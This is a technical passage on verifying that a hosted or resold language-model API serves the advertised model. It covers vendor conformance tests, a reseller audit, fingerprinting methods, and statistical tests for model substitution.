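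Low precision, the cause people usually suspect, had little effect on performance in these tests. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights were in line with the 8-bit reference, at 97.2 to 104.2, and so was the one 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open. The programmer Simon Willison concluded in August 2025 that knowing a host's quantization may not be enough to predict how its copy of a model will perform. An evaluator who has promised a result for the 8-bit weights should still not use a 4-bit endpoint, because these tests cover only three abilities and can miss small losses.

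### Moonshot's checks on other companies' Kimi endpoints

Willison also called for a conformance suite, a standard set of tests that any host of a model could run. Moonshot AI publishes one for its Kimi models, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own endpoint. It measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and what share of its tool calls follow the required format.

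The first measure is the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls).

Because of random sampling, even Moonshot's own endpoint gives results that vary between runs. Its repeated runs on Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 76% agreement, and Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. In the results of 15 November 2025, 9 of 11 hosting companies met that threshold.

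That margin is narrower than it sounds. Moonshot's endpoint called a tool on 1,958 of the 4,000 requests. The host Chutes called one on 3,657 and still got an F1 score of 68.1%. A host that called a tool on every request would get 2 × 1,958 / (4,000 + 1,958), or 65.7%, so the raw number of calls is worth checking as well as the F1 score.

A host can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. On an earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, the host Groq formatted every call correctly but had an F1 score of 69.5%, below that model's minimum of 80%. Another host, Together, met the minimum, but only 72% of its calls had the right format. A host's result on one model also may not hold for another. Chutes passed on K2 0905 but failed on K2 Thinking.

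In Moonshot's own trials, self-hosting did no better than the weaker hosts. With K2 0905, 76% of the tool calls had the right format on vLLM and 73% on SGLang, a similar engine. Part of the difference from Moonshot's endpoint lies outside the weights. The endpoint renames the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, and Moonshot advises hosts to add software that forces the output into the required format. An evaluator has to decide whether the model they intend to test includes these additions.

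Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader version, released with Kimi K2.6. This version first checks that the host enforces the correct decoding settings, because misuse of these settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported. It then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test, AIME 2025, requires long answers and is meant to expose faults that short tests miss. A host should match the scores of Moonshot's own endpoint, which were 98.4% on AIME 2025, 91.0% on the image-reading test OCRBench and 78.8% on MMMU Pro Vision. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

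Moonshot competes with the companies it grades, and it uses its own endpoint's responses as the correct answers. However, it has published half of the tool-call requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* makes the comparison available in a public harness, so evaluators can test a host themselves.

### What the reseller audit found

All these comparisons assume that the host is trying to run the named model, which is uncertain for the shadow APIs described at the start. To find these APIs, Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had public code. Ninety-two of the projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of those sent requests to at least one reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, collected more addresses from the code they found, and repeated this until no new ones appeared.

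Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the 187 papers collected. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the audit, so nobody can now check what they were running.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models through each of three resellers (A, E and H), for a total of 24 endpoints. They compared the answers with those from the official endpoints and took a *fingerprint* of each reseller endpoint, a pattern in the answers that helps to identify the model. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model unusually poorly.

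In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, we would expect about one false alarm among 24 endpoints, far fewer than the 11 that were flagged. But in four of those 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution.

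The fingerprints and the scores often pointed in different directions:

| Model requested | Reseller | Closest fingerprint | Accuracy against the official endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E and H | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 37% on MedQA, against 83.82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 points lower on AIME 2025 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | A | DeepSeek Chat | 39 points lower on AIME 2025 |
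| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | 2 to 8 points lower on AIME 2025 |

The fall on MedQA is the audit's most striking result, but all three endpoints had the right fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, this was the same kind of fault as at the hosting companies that shortened the model's reasoning. In the GPT-5 row, the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, but it is hard to believe that such a small open model came within 8 points of GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Although the fingerprint is decent evidence that the answers didn't look like GPT-5's, it is weak evidence that GLM-4-9B wrote them.

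For this reason, the researchers treat a different score, refusal rate or response time only as a divergence from the official endpoint. When the fingerprint matches a specific other model, they call it evidence of substitution, but not proof of what was running or of the reseller's intent. Passing a test also proves little. A formal test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at reseller A on AIME 2025, even though its accuracy was 40 points lower than on the official endpoint.

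The shifts in harmfulness scores mentioned at the start differ greatly in size. In one set of jailbreak attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, where a higher score means more harmful answers. A safety researcher using a reseller would have seriously underestimated that attack. GPT-5 mini's score doubled at reseller A, but only from 0.02 to 0.04. On 100 harmful requests, a handful of answers could account for that difference.

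Evaluators can't count on a higher price to protect them from a loss of accuracy. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy (p = 0.49). They conclude that price does not indicate quality, but 24 endpoints from three sellers are too few to support so strong a conclusion.

### Which route to take

Evaluators who want to describe open weights should run the weights themselves if they can afford it, and reproduce a published score for each kind of ability they test. If they can't, they should pick a host that has recently matched a reference on a similar test, then rerun a sample of that test, since the host may have changed its settings. If they use a gateway, they should restrict every request to that host, which OpenRouter allows, and test the whole route. Epoch AI recorded rate-limit errors and cut-off answers from the host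 Fireworks specifically when using it through OpenRouter.

Evaluators testing a closed model can choose between the developer's endpoint and a cloud service that has a documented arrangement with the developer, such as Microsoft's Azure for OpenAI's models. If the result is meant to describe a particular service, evaluators should test that service, including its faults.

Some researchers can reach a closed model only through a reseller, because the developer doesn't sell in their country or charges too much. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking a co-author in a supported country to send the requests through the official API, or using an open-weight model if the study doesn't need that particular closed one. Either option is better than trying to vet a reseller.

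If neither is possible, they propose four checks, and would avoid any endpoint that fails one:

1. Send at least 24 fingerprinting queries. The closest match must be the advertised model, at no more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's distance from its stored fingerprint.
2. Run a formal test for equal distributions against official answers.
3. Repeat a benchmark in at least three sessions. The standard deviation of the accuracy must stay within 5%, and that of the response time within 15% of its average.
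4. Look up the company's legal registration.

The first two checks need answers from the official endpoint, which these researchers lack, so someone else has to supply the answers. The limit on response times also looks too strict for reasoning models if evaluators apply it to single requests. OpenAI's own endpoint had a standard deviation of 189 seconds for GPT-5 on AIME 2025, so it would pass only if the average answer took at least 21 minutes. Comparing the average time of each session makes more sense.

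A reseller can pass a check and switch models the next day. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise repeating a few fingerprinting queries daily or every few thousand requests, and publishing the raw responses with the endpoint's address and the dates of access. Even if the reseller passes every check, the evaluators should name it next to the score, as in "GPT-5 as sold by this service in March".

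## Recognising a remote model from its answers

Evaluators who can access a model only through an endpoint have to infer which model it is from the responses. They can ask the model what it is, read the provider's labels, or compare its answers with those of known models.

### Asking the model its name

A model's statements about itself come from its training data and system prompt, either of which can contain the wrong name. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked several chat models who they were and who had designed them. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat answered correctly, but Mixtral-8x7B gave its name as BlenderBot 3.0, an old Meta chatbot, and OpenChat 3.5 gave its name as GPT-4. This is probably because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, which include the older model's name. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) list 14 models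 that gave a wrong name. Of all the models they tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 correctly gave its exact version.

A system prompt can also override a correct answer. When Gubri and colleagues used a system prompt to tell GPT-4 Turbo that it was Anthropic's Claude, the model identified itself as Claude. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three open models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models then identified themselves correctly much less often. Without such a prompt, the models gave only their family and developer. When asked about their size or numerical precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Even a correct answer is therefore little help in working out which version is running.

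False answers about a model's identity can still help tell models apart if they are consistent. Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi". Fingerprinting tools use such differences.

### What the provider's labels can show

The *model* field is only as trustworthy as whoever runs the server. OpenAI's API can also return a string called *system_fingerprint*, identifying the configuration of the servers that handled the request. OpenAI introduced it so that developers who want repeatable outputs could notice changes on its side. If the string changes during a run, evaluators know that something about the service changed, but not whether the weights did. An unchanged string doesn't prove that nothing relevant changed, because evaluators have to trust OpenAI to update it, and an intermediary can copy an old one.

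Anthropic cryptographically signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its servers can recognise a genuine block when a developer sends it back later in the conversation. Because the signature is hard to fake, a block passed on by a reseller very probably came from a Claude model if Anthropic's own API accepts it. However, the reseller could have attached the block to an answer from another model, and one genuine block doesn't show which model answered the other requests.

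Response times are weaker evidence. In the reseller audit, Zhang and colleagues measured how much response times varied on 24 endpoints in each of two tests. In 31 of the 48 cases, the times varied more than 1.2 times as much as on the official endpoint. Switching between models could cause this, but so could retries or a busy server.

### How LLMmap matches answers to a library

LLMmap, the tool that Zhang and colleagues used for their fingerprints, identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed queries:

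1. **Choosing the queries.** Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates and searched for the combination that worked best. A good query gets different answers from different models but similar answers from one model under different system prompts. Among the most effective were questions about who created the model and harmful requests, since models word their refusals differently and a system prompt rarely changes the wording.
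2. **Turning the answers into numbers.** An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, turns each query and each answer into 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then combines all eight pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, called a vector.
3. **Training the network.** The developers trained it to place vectors from the same model close together, even when the system prompt or decoding settings differed, and vectors from different models far apart.
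4. **Finding the nearest match.** The tool compares the new vector with a library that holds one for each known model. It returns the nearest model and the distance to it.

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 42 models, using system prompts and settings that the network had not seen in training. A version that could choose only among those 42 was right 95.3% of the time. The version with a library, which users can extend without retraining the network, was right 91% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81% for models added to the library after training, which is the relevant figure for anyone adding a new release. If the model is missing from the library, the nearest match is always wrong. An additional classifier meant to detect missing models was right in about 82% of cases.

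The tool can also confuse a model with a fine-tuned version of it. Of the 42 models, it was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version.

Later tests of LLMmap gave different results. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with known models, it was right 96% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. But they chose these swaps to resemble the ones LLMmap had already reported among the resellers, so the test favoured swaps LLMmap could detect. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added 16 newer models to the original library, and LLMmap raised a false alarm on 5 of them. They then tried five of the models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens) and added documents. LLMmap wrongly flagged the right model in 19 of 30 trials and missed 14 of 60 swaps.

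The network's age may explain part of the difference. Fang and colleagues used the network as its developers had trained it in 2024, while Zhang and colleagues trained a fingerprint database for current models. Fang and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), a harder test by other researchers, used LLMmap to rank the possible parent models of 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. The 95% from 2024 is not a safe estimate for current models.

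A dishonest host can also evade the test by recognising the eight fixed queries and forwarding them to the genuine model. This matters less for an accidental mix-up, where nobody is trying to pass the test.

### Prompts that make one model give a set answer

The method in *TRAP* starts by asking a model for a random string of four digits. This request alone is a poor fingerprint. Three of the models Gubri and colleagues tried always answered "1234", and Llama-2-13B-chat always answered "4529" under its default system prompt but "8273" under a marketing one.

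They therefore chose a target number and added a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the request. Over 1,500 steps, a program adjusted these tokens to make one particular model as likely as possible to answer with the target. The program needs that model's weights to calculate which changes will help. It also has to avoid words for numbers, or other models may also answer with the target. One string made without this precaution included "forty", "sevenones" and "XIII", and a different model consistently answered with the target, 4713.

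With the precaution, Llama-2-7B-chat gave its target number 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97.0% and Guanaco-7B 100%. Other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. Gubri and colleagues wanted to catch unauthorised uses of a model, so they would raise an alarm when the target number appeared. An evaluator checking that an endpoint serves the expected model would raise one when any other number appeared. A single prompt for Llama-2-7B-chat would then catch at least 99.8% of swaps and raise a false alarm on 4.8% of endpoints that do serve the expected model. If the evaluator sends two such prompts and raises the alarm only when both fail, the false alarm rate falls to 0.048², or about 0.2%, if the failures are independent.

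The results of several identifying prompts will not be independent if the host has added a system prompt, because it can disable all of them at once. The method failed under some of the eight alternative system prompts that Gubri and colleagues tried. Changing the temperature did less harm, and at settings up to 1 the model still gave the target answer at least 81% of the time.

The method can distinguish some closely related models. Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA model, yet prompts made for Guanaco-7B did not work on Vicuna-7B. Two successive checkpoints from one training run are much more alike than these two models, so the same prompt might well work on both. Evaluators of a closed model would also need its developer to make the prompts.

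### Fingerprints planted during training

A developer can also train a secret response into the model before releasing it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes doing this to 11 models with ten secret keys. Each key is a nonsensical string drawn from sources such as classical Chinese and the Japanese names of Pokémon, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The model learns to answer every key with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training this into a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one GPU. To check an endpoint, the developer sends one or more of the keys and sees whether it answers with that word.

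The researchers report that every fingerprint survived later fine-tuning. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), a newer version of the idea, the fingerprints also survived quantization, and most models kept them after fine-tuning on two datasets. This persistence helps a developer identify altered copies of their model, but it is a drawback for an evaluator because an altered copy gives the same answer as the original.

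Planting a new key in each checkpoint would avoid the problem. An earlier checkpoint would not give the right answer to the newest key, so a single request could reveal that the earlier checkpoint was being served. The developer would have to cooperate, though, and a dishonest host that has seen a key can program the right answer.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, needs access only to the official endpoint and the suspect one. It asks about facts that the intended model barely knows. Most models agree on common facts, and a model may give a different answer each time when asked about very obscure ones. Questions between these extremes can distinguish models, because one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others answer differently.

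The auditor has the intended model propose obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane (126 °C, according to GPT-5.4), then asks it for each value several times and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. Usually, the auditor also drops questions that a small model answers the same way. This left between 105 and 681 questions per model, which the auditor sends in groups of ten, so a check takes about 11 to 70 requests.

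The intended model then answers all the questions again, which shows how often it disagrees with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. That rate could be low by chance, so the auditor uses its 99% upper confidence limit, about 4.4%. The suspect endpoint fails if a model with that mismatch rate would produce at least as many mismatches less than 5% of the time. For Sonnet 4.6, this means 16 or more mismatches. One reseller failed with about 30 mismatches (13.4%), and another passed with about 12 (5.4%).

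Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. KBF detected all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, including 12 within one model family, and raised no false alarms on the 16 honest endpoints. In the trials with altered system prompts that caused LLMmap so much trouble, it caught all 60 swaps with no false alarms. The most expensive check, for GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. Nobody else appears to have repeated these tests yet, and the result depends on several conditions:

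- **The direction of the swap.** KBF missed 13 of the 85 swaps to a model in a higher price class, mostly when the intended model was the small GPT-4.1-nano. A stronger model knows many of the same facts. Fang and colleagues leave these swaps out of their main result because a seller has no reason to make them, but a forgotten setting can easily send requests to a more expensive model.
- **The share of swapped requests.** With two rounds of questions, KBF needed between 15% and 55% of requests to go to the substitute before it detected the swap 95% of the time. It would usually miss a share like the 8% in the first section's example.
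- **Age.** After about six months, GLM-5's official endpoint disagreed with its own earlier answers on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%. An auditor with old questions would have accused honest resellers.
- **Instructions about precision.** One model failed its own test when a system prompt told it to give approximate answers.
- **Unusable replies.** KBF leaves out replies that contain no valid number. A stub that always returns the same polite sentence would therefore produce no mismatches and pass, unless the auditor also requires a minimum number of valid answers.

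### Detecting small modifications

KBF also tolerates quantization. It flagged none of nine endpoints that served compressed copies of two models. This works for an evaluator who only wants to confirm that the model is GLM-4.7, but not for one who has promised a result at full precision. A question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from the original.

A remote model's answers often contain too little information to identify it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from copies with 8-bit weights, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing different sizes within a family.

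Some methods detect small changes but can't identify the cause. A model asked for random numbers or words produces some more often than others, and these frequencies shift with quantization and serving software as well as with the weights. Fang and colleagues cite one such method, IRIS, that distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. With another method, 10 of 34 such pairs looked less alike than some pairs of different models. A detected difference may therefore mean only that the host uses different software.

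*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method meant to ignore such harmless differences. The auditor runs the intended model's weights locally and calculates how improbable each of 200 answers from the endpoint would be for that model, then adjusts for temperature and counts the answers that still look very improbable. The alarm threshold comes from the model's own answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

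How well it works depends on how closely the substitute is related to the intended model. These are the detection rates when the intended model was Qwen3.8-27B and 10% of the requests went to another model:

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
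| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the method still detected only 7% of swaps when a quarter of the requests went to the older release. The same older model was much easier to detect when another host served it, so the result depended on the serving set-up as well as the weights.

### How often an alarm is right

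Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if swaps are rare. Suppose a check flags 95% of swapped endpoints and 5% of honest ones, and evaluators use it where 2% of endpoints are swapped. Out of 1,000 endpoints, 20 are swapped, and the check flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. The probability that a flagged endpoint is really swapped is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28%.

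An endpoint that passes is much more certain to be honest: only one of the 932 that pass is swapped.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the assumptions. If the check flagged honest endpoints as often as LLMmap did in the test with 16 models (31%), only about 6% of its alarms would be right. If a quarter of the endpoints were swapped, as might happen among unofficial resellers, 86% of the original check's alarms would be right. Fang and colleagues later repeated KBF's test of honest endpoints on 28 models, again without a false alarm. That makes 44 trials in all, which by the rule of thumb used earlier means a true rate below about 7% (3/44), so KBF's rate could still be 5%.

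Evaluators should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to run a second check before they accuse a host or discard results. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, an endpoint that fails both has about an 88% chance of having been swapped. Repeating the same queries does not give independent errors, because an unusual system prompt would cause the same false alarm twice. It is better to use a different method, or at least new questions.

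### When a fingerprint is enough

Fingerprinting is good at catching cases where a model from another family, or a much smaller model, answers all the requests. KBF is the best-supported method for this when the official endpoint is available. Evaluators can run it before the evaluation for less than a dollar, and count the valid answers to rule out a stub.

A matching fingerprint is not enough when the result depends on the exact checkpoint. The near-final and released versions of o1 may have been even more alike than the two Qwen releases that *API-TAIL* often failed to separate. A match also does not confirm the configuration. The resellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint despite their low scores. In these cases, evaluators need the developer's records, a hash of the weights, or a direct comparison with a reference deployment in the same configuration.

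## Testing whether an endpoint serves the reference model

An evaluator who has a copy of the intended model's weights can test whether the endpoint's answers could have come from that copy. This is a standard statistical problem, and it doesn't require identifying which model is answering. For a closed model, the evaluator can instead compare the endpoint's answers with answers from the official endpoint, or from the same endpoint a month earlier.

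### False alarms and power

The test's *null hypothesis* is that the endpoint and the reference deployment give each possible answer to a prompt with the same probability. The evaluator collects answers from both, reduces the difference between them to one number, and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a limit chosen beforehand, usually 5%, the evaluator flags the endpoint.

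The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of flagging an endpoint that does serve the reference model, and the *power* is the probability of flagging one that doesn't. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flags every endpoint has 100% power. Power depends on which model is substituted, what share of requests it answers, and how many requests the evaluator sends. For example, a test that always catches a model from another family may almost never catch an 8-bit copy of the reference model.

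### Why the same prompt gives different text

The simplest test would be to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and check whether the endpoint and the reference model produce identical text. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts. The hosting companies' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machine.

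The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same graphics chip, gives exactly the same result each time. Unpredictable timing among the chip's parallel units, which many engineers blamed, is therefore not the main reason the order varies.

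The size of a *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together, depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. The routines that do the arithmetic split long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding determines which one comes next, and the texts diverge from there. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 requests with the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

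Such *batch-invariant* routines are now available in common inference engines, but they are slow. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) measured drops of up to 74% in how much text a server can produce. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown by fixing only the few choices that depend on the batch. Its system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the ordinary engines, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) describes another remedy, which keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size, but also notes that current serving systems don't give reproducible output.

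Evaluators can therefore make their own reference deployment repeatable, but they can't assume a remote endpoint is. Even two deterministic servers may give different outputs if their chips or software versions differ. A usable test has to compare how often the endpoint and the reference deployment give each answer, and allow for some variation.

### How many questions a benchmark comparison needs

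Evaluators could also run a benchmark on both sides and compare the scores. If each side answers n different questions and the true scores are near p, detecting a gap of d with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

questions per side. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With p = 60%, a gap of 5 points takes 0.48 × 7.84 / 0.05², or about 1,500 questions per side, and a gap of 2 points takes about 9,400. The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would reliably reveal only a gap of about 14 points.

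If the endpoint and the reference model answer the same questions, as in a retest of a released checkpoint, and disagree on 10% of them, detecting a 2-point gap takes only about 0.10 × 7.84 / 0.02², or 1,960 questions. But many substitutes lower accuracy by less than 2 points. Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% on MMLU for Llama-3-70B and 77.84% for an 8-bit copy. Detecting that difference with separate questions for each model would take about 250,000 questions per model, but MMLU has only 14,042.

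A benchmark measures what most readers care about, and if nobody can tell a substitute's score from the reference model's, the substitution has hardly distorted the result. But the host still hasn't served the model at the precision it promised, and the substitute may behave differently on tests that the evaluator didn't repeat. A lower score is hard to interpret if the host doesn't disclose its sampling temperature, because a high temperature can also reduce accuracy.

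### Model Equality Testing

Whole answers contain much more information than a mark of right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare them with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Take two reference answers to the same prompt, a and a′, and two from the endpoint, b and b′. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Then

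MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E is the average over prompts and pairs of answers. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also agree at 12, and one of each agree at only 10. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If both sides served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be near zero.

A *permutation test* gives the p-value. The evaluator pools the answers from the endpoint and the reference model, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD. The evaluator repeats the split perhaps 1,000 times. If 20 of those splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 2%.

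With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that differed in precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text's source. The test must compare characters instead of tokens when the tokenizers differ, and with characters it always detected a swap between models of different families. Its power to distinguish Llama-3.1 8B from the much larger Llama-3.1 70B was 75%.

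In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All four endpoints from Perplexity, an AI search company, failed. The MMD between its Llama-3 8B and Meta's was about as large as the MMD between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

That doesn't mean Perplexity was serving another model. Among the published samples are three continuations of one book reference, and Perplexity's copy gave the same publisher and year in all of them, while the reference gave varied details. A lower temperature would have this effect. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that they didn't share the results with any audited company before publication.)

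The test is poor at detecting partial substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from each of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Much of this loss occurs because, when a substitute answers a share r of the requests, the MMD is r² times its value for a complete swap. In the example above, a 20% share would reduce it from 4 to 0.04 × 4 = 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from noise with only a few hundred answers.

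### Ranking each answer among the reference's own

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, measure how typical each endpoint answer is of the reference model. The evaluator sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once, then generates 100 answers to each prompt locally, which requires the reference model's weights.

The reference model then scores every answer. At each position, the model's most likely token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up of the model's favourite tokens scores 0. For prompt i, the evaluator calculates

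rᵢ = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, and the values of rᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it serves another model, they tend to bunch up, often near 1. The *Cramér–von Mises statistic* measures the bunching. With the n values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

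ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

Four values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a test statistic of 0.02, while 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78. At the 5% level, the evaluator would flag a statistic above roughly 0.46.

A dishonest host can't easily recognise the rank test, because its prompts look like normal traffic and none repeats. The rank test is also unaffected by some harmless differences that cause the MMD test to flag a model. When Zhu and colleagues audited Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each answer and so shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged it only 19% of the time even before the fix.

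The rank test had 39% power to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 21% for the MMD test, averaged over shares of substituted requests from none to all. Neither test could detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. The rank statistic depends on the square of the share of requests substituted, so detecting a share half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

### When honest hosts use different configurations

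Both tests compare the endpoint with one reference deployment, but an honest host may use a different temperature or precision, a penalty for repeated words, or a default system prompt, often without documenting it. Zhu and colleagues found that their test detects changes in decoding settings and consider this an advantage. It is useful when the evaluator has promised a particular temperature and the host claims to apply it, but when the evaluator only wants to know whether the host serves the right weights, every such detection is a false alarm.

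To avoid these false alarms, the evaluator can test the *composite* null hypothesis that at least one legitimate configuration of the intended model would produce the observed answers. Gao and colleagues used a small version of this in their audit, flagging an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights.

Substitution is harder to detect when more configurations count as legitimate, because the threshold must be loose enough to pass the most unusual one. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 changes the distribution of every answer, while sending 10% of requests to a different model leaves the other 90% of answers unaffected. A test based on averages that allows for the temperature change will therefore rarely detect the substitution.

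*API-TAIL* measured how much this reduces power. It recalibrated both older tests on a pool of 16 or 18 legitimate configurations, and both had zero power when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests. To fit the budget, it had given the MMD test two answers per prompt, where Gao and colleagues used ten. With ten answers and a pool of 11 configurations, the test still had zero power against either substitute tried, even when the substitute answered 25% of the requests.

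The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted and ran the rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result is still plausible, since squaring a 10% share leaves 1% of the original signal.

### How API-TAIL counts improbable answers

The previous section outlined how *API-TAIL* counts improbable answers. In detail, the calculation has four steps.

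1. **Scoring each answer.** The *surprisal* of a token is minus its log-probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. At each position t and temperature T, the copy gives the surprisal of the token in the answer, sₜ(T), the average surprisal to expect there, Hₜ(T), and the variance, σₜ²(T). The answer's standardized score is

   z(T) = Σ[sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)] / √Σσₜ²(T).

   If an answer's total surprisal is 38, the expected total is 24 and the standard deviation is 4, then z = 14/4 = 3.5.

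2. **Fitting the temperature.** The evaluator doesn't know the host's temperature, so a program tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one at which the z scores of all the answers add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that an honest host's settings cause across the whole batch of answers.

3. **Counting.** The program counts the answers whose z is still above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one answer in 740 would exceed 3 by chance.

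4. **Comparing with the threshold.** The evaluator has already generated answers under each legitimate configuration and found the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below. The highest of these counts is the threshold, and the evaluator flags the endpoint if its own count is higher.

The temperature fit is essential. Without it, the power against the main substitute fell to zero in three of the four test conditions. (There were two intended models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, each tested with short answers at fixed settings and with longer answers at the host's defaults.)

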